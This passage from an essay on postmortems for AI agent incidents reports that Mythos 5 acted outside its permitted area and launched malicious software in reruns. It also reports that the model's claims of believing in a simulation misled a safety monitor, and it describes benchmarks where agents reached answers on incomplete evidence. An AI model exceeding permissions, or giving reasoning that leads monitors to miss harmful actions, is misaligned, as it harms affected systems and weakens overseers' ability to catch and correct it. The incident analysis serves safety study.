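The argument is weaker for models, because a developer can retrain a model. The model's conduct can also make a difference when everything else stays the same. Anthropic had several models continue from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its most harmful plan. On the next turn, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, the newer Mythos 5.1 about 85%, and Claude Opus 5 every time. But at a decision point from another incident, Opus 5 almost never held back, so switching to a newer model does not fix the problem in every case.

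If accidents need several faults at once, an agent's conduct and its permissions can both be causes, so it is more useful to ask who can change each one than which one caused the failure. A company that rents a model can't retrain it, so its postmortem should concentrate on permissions and backups. The company should also send the trace to the developer, which can't narrow a customer's access tokens but can correct the model's conduct for every customer at once.

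### Anthropic's two accounts

Anthropic published its first account on 30 July 2026, six days after it identified three of the incidents. It invoked "blameless postmortem culture" and wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. It stated as fact that Claude had believed the real systems were part of a simulation, and called that belief arguably reasonable. The evidence that Claude held this belief was mainly what the models had written in their reasoning.

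In September, Anthropic withdrew this claim, conceding that the models' own statements had been too weak a basis for firm conclusions about their beliefs. By then it had run experiments in which separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each tool result from the incident by itself. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said that the systems were real at about 1% of its actions.

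Anthropic also edited the session to add stronger signs that the internet was real, then reran it. If the model was acting only because it thought the internet was simulated, these signs should have made it stop. At one point, they raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still went outside its permitted area in about 45% of reruns, a rate similar to before. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet kept it from uploading its malicious software there, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of reruns.

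The stated belief therefore had some influence on what the model did, but it explained the behavior poorly. Blameless postmortems assume that everyone did the right thing with the information they had, usually as a courtesy that encourages people to talk. In July this assumption became a factual claim about a model, and later tests cast doubt on it. A postmortem can avoid blaming people and still test whether the assumption holds for the agent.

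The September account leaves open whether Mythos 5 was aware of misleading anyone. Anthropic found no sign that it was, but the tools used to examine the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence either way. Anthropic still trusts the model's written reasoning and answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting those. Anthropic was also investigating its own product, although it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models.

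### What the agent should contribute

The most valuable thing an agent leaves behind is the untouched trace. The harness should export it to a place where the agent can't edit it, before any part of the session is shortened to save space. The agent can then draft a timeline in which every entry points to a log. For the example of the deleted bookings, it might begin like this:

| Time | Event | Evidence | Belief behind the action | When the agent stated the belief |
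|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:57 | The agent reads a file that labels the bookings as test data | Trace, step 41 | None needed | – |
| 10:00 | It deletes 2,000 bookings | Trace, step 43; database log | The bookings are test data | At the time, in step 42 |
| 10:00 | It doesn't check which database it is using | No such command in the trace | The label was enough | Later, at 10:55, when an engineer asked |
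| 10:43 | It pauses the emails to customers without a booking | Scheduler log | The emails would go to people with valid bookings | At the time, in step 58 |

The last column matters because the agent knew the outcome by 10:55, and hindsight can distort its account as it can a person's. A belief the agent recorded before the deletion is better evidence, though it may not be the real reason the agent acted.

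Google recommends circulating a postmortem within about a week, while memories are fresh. An agent should write its notes sooner, before its session ends or the harness next summarises it. When Anthropic questioned copies of Mythos 5 at different points, the share of answers that acknowledged real-world effects rose from near zero to about 40% after one such summary, although the facts had not changed. The notes should cover what the agent relied on, what it left unchecked and which operations had an unknown outcome.

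Investigators can also return an agent to the moment before the accident, which they can't do with a person. They load the trace up to 09:59 into a new session with simulated tools and ask what the agent thinks the records are. Open questions should come first, because Anthropic often got different answers to "What's going on?" and to a pointed question about the internet. They should also ask several copies. If the copies give different reasons, none of the answers is good evidence.

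The agent's explanation is a hypothesis that investigators can test with the same method. If the agent blames the label, they can run the session from 09:56 20 times with the original label and 20 times with a correct one. If the agent deletes the bookings 18 times with the original label and twice with the correct one, the label probably mattered. If it deletes them 18 times with the original and 17 times with the correct one, the cause is something else, such as an instruction to free up space. As with Anthropic's reruns, a large difference between the rates is more informative than their exact values.

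Reviewers should read the commands and their results before they read the agent's reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's talk of a simulation led the program to treat those actions as permitted. With the reasoning removed, the program flagged about 50%.

### Postmortems written by AI

A company might also ask an AI model to find the cause or write the whole postmortem. Early results were poor. Budichenko (2026) cites a test on 335 real failures. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found the cause in 11.34% of cases, and models sounded confident whether or not they were right. InfoQ (2025) reported on a study by Tomasz Szandała with eight staged failures. Three models were right 44% to 58% of the time, while human engineers were right 62% of the time.

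*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, mostly from 2025, on 754 recorded faults in two online applications. The best scores were 78% on one application and 68% on the other. The researchers also checked whether each agent had gathered enough evidence to justify its answer. In one case, a service sent traffic only to programs with a certain label, and the programs meant to receive the traffic lacked that label. An agent that read the service's settings but not the programs' labels could name the fault without confirming it.

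On the first application, GPT-5 answered correctly in 68% of cases, but nearly half of those answers (33.1% of all cases) had incomplete evidence. Coding agents also show this problem. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a study in which up to 23.2% of the solutions that passed their tests came from chaotic or unverified work. A correct guess may be enough to end an outage, but a postmortem needs evidence that convinces the people who will spend months carrying out its actions.

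Newer models would probably score higher, but these tests are easier than real investigations. *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails* (2026) notes that the tests typically give the model the time of the fault and a fixed period to examine. On the harder application in *Cloud-OpsBench*, GPT-5 diagnosed 89% of medium faults and none of the hard ones, where the service slowed down even though every part of it could look healthy.

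For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 public incident reports and asked eight models to infer the cause from a title and a short summary, without logs. They scored the answers by similarity to what the engineers had written. On the measure meant to capture meaning, every model's top answers averaged between 77 and 83 out of 100. The researchers warn that an answer can score well and still name the wrong cause, so these scores are weak evidence of accuracy.

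*DeepFaith* (2026), a study of reports about cyberattacks, found that the rate of invented events was 21.4% for a plain model and 6.1% for a system that had to tie its statements to evidence. Omissions may be the larger problem. *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (Nirujan and Abdel Latif, 2026) examined 80 summaries and found missing information in about 47.9% and fabricated content in 12.3%. Omissions are also harder to notice, because a reader can check an invented event against the logs but the text gives no sign that an event is missing.

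In *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future* (2026), Lorin Hochstein is happy for AI to gather the material for a postmortem but not to write it. He argues that code gets tested even if nobody reads it closely, and that responders soon find out whether an AI's advice during an outage works. A postmortem faces no such test, so a wrong one can sit in the archive for years. Linking each claim to a log entry lets readers check some of the facts, but it can't show that the right people discussed the right causes. An agent that caused the incident should therefore supply the timeline and leave the analysis of causes to others.

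Even gathering evidence requires care. In one of Wu's incidents, a nightly job was meant to collect findings from the system's stored notes, but a bug filled its cache with error messages. A model turned those messages into a confident report about a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face. In another, the operating system blocked the diagnostic tools for weeks, so they returned nothing, and this was recorded as "normal" in the investigation. An agent should record whether a search found nothing or was blocked.

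### Turning an incident into a lasting change

Agents don't remember a postmortem unless someone puts it in their context, so its lessons have to take another form.

| Form | Example for the deleted bookings | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Permission change | The agent's account can no longer delete production bookings | The agent can still overwrite them |
| Test | A copy of the system with the wrong label, where the agent must find out which database it is using | The agent may recognise the test |
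| Training case | Many varied tasks in which a label contradicts other evidence | Only the model's developer can usually do this |

The permission change should come first, because it works even if the agent makes the same mistake again. A new test should be shown to fail against the old setup before anyone relies on it. Wu discovered 67 checks that had been running empty code for months and passing every time. The problem was noticed only when someone deliberately broke the system and a check still passed.

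Anthropic has turned its incidents into standard tests for new models. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the test can't show how often they would do the same on a real system. Anthropic had never tested models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution, and it expects that there are other gaps in its testing.

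A company can easily make the mistake of fixing only its last failure. If it corrects only the one wrong label, the next wrong label will cause another deletion. A broader fix would be a rule that agents never treat a label as proof of which database they are using. A stronger one would make the database refuse deletions from the agent's account. In Wu's record, every failure that recurred had led to only a single repair. None of the failures that led to automatic checks across the whole system had recurred by the end of the study, though only weeks had passed.

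Adding checks can't catch every failure, and it can do damage itself. One of Wu's fixes for a hidden failure silently stopped 20 other scripts. In 12 of the 15 incidents Wu reviewed, the existing checks had missed the problem because nobody had thought of that kind of failure. People reading the system's output as ordinary users found about 70% of the hidden failures, so Wu now sets aside half an hour a week just to read it that way.
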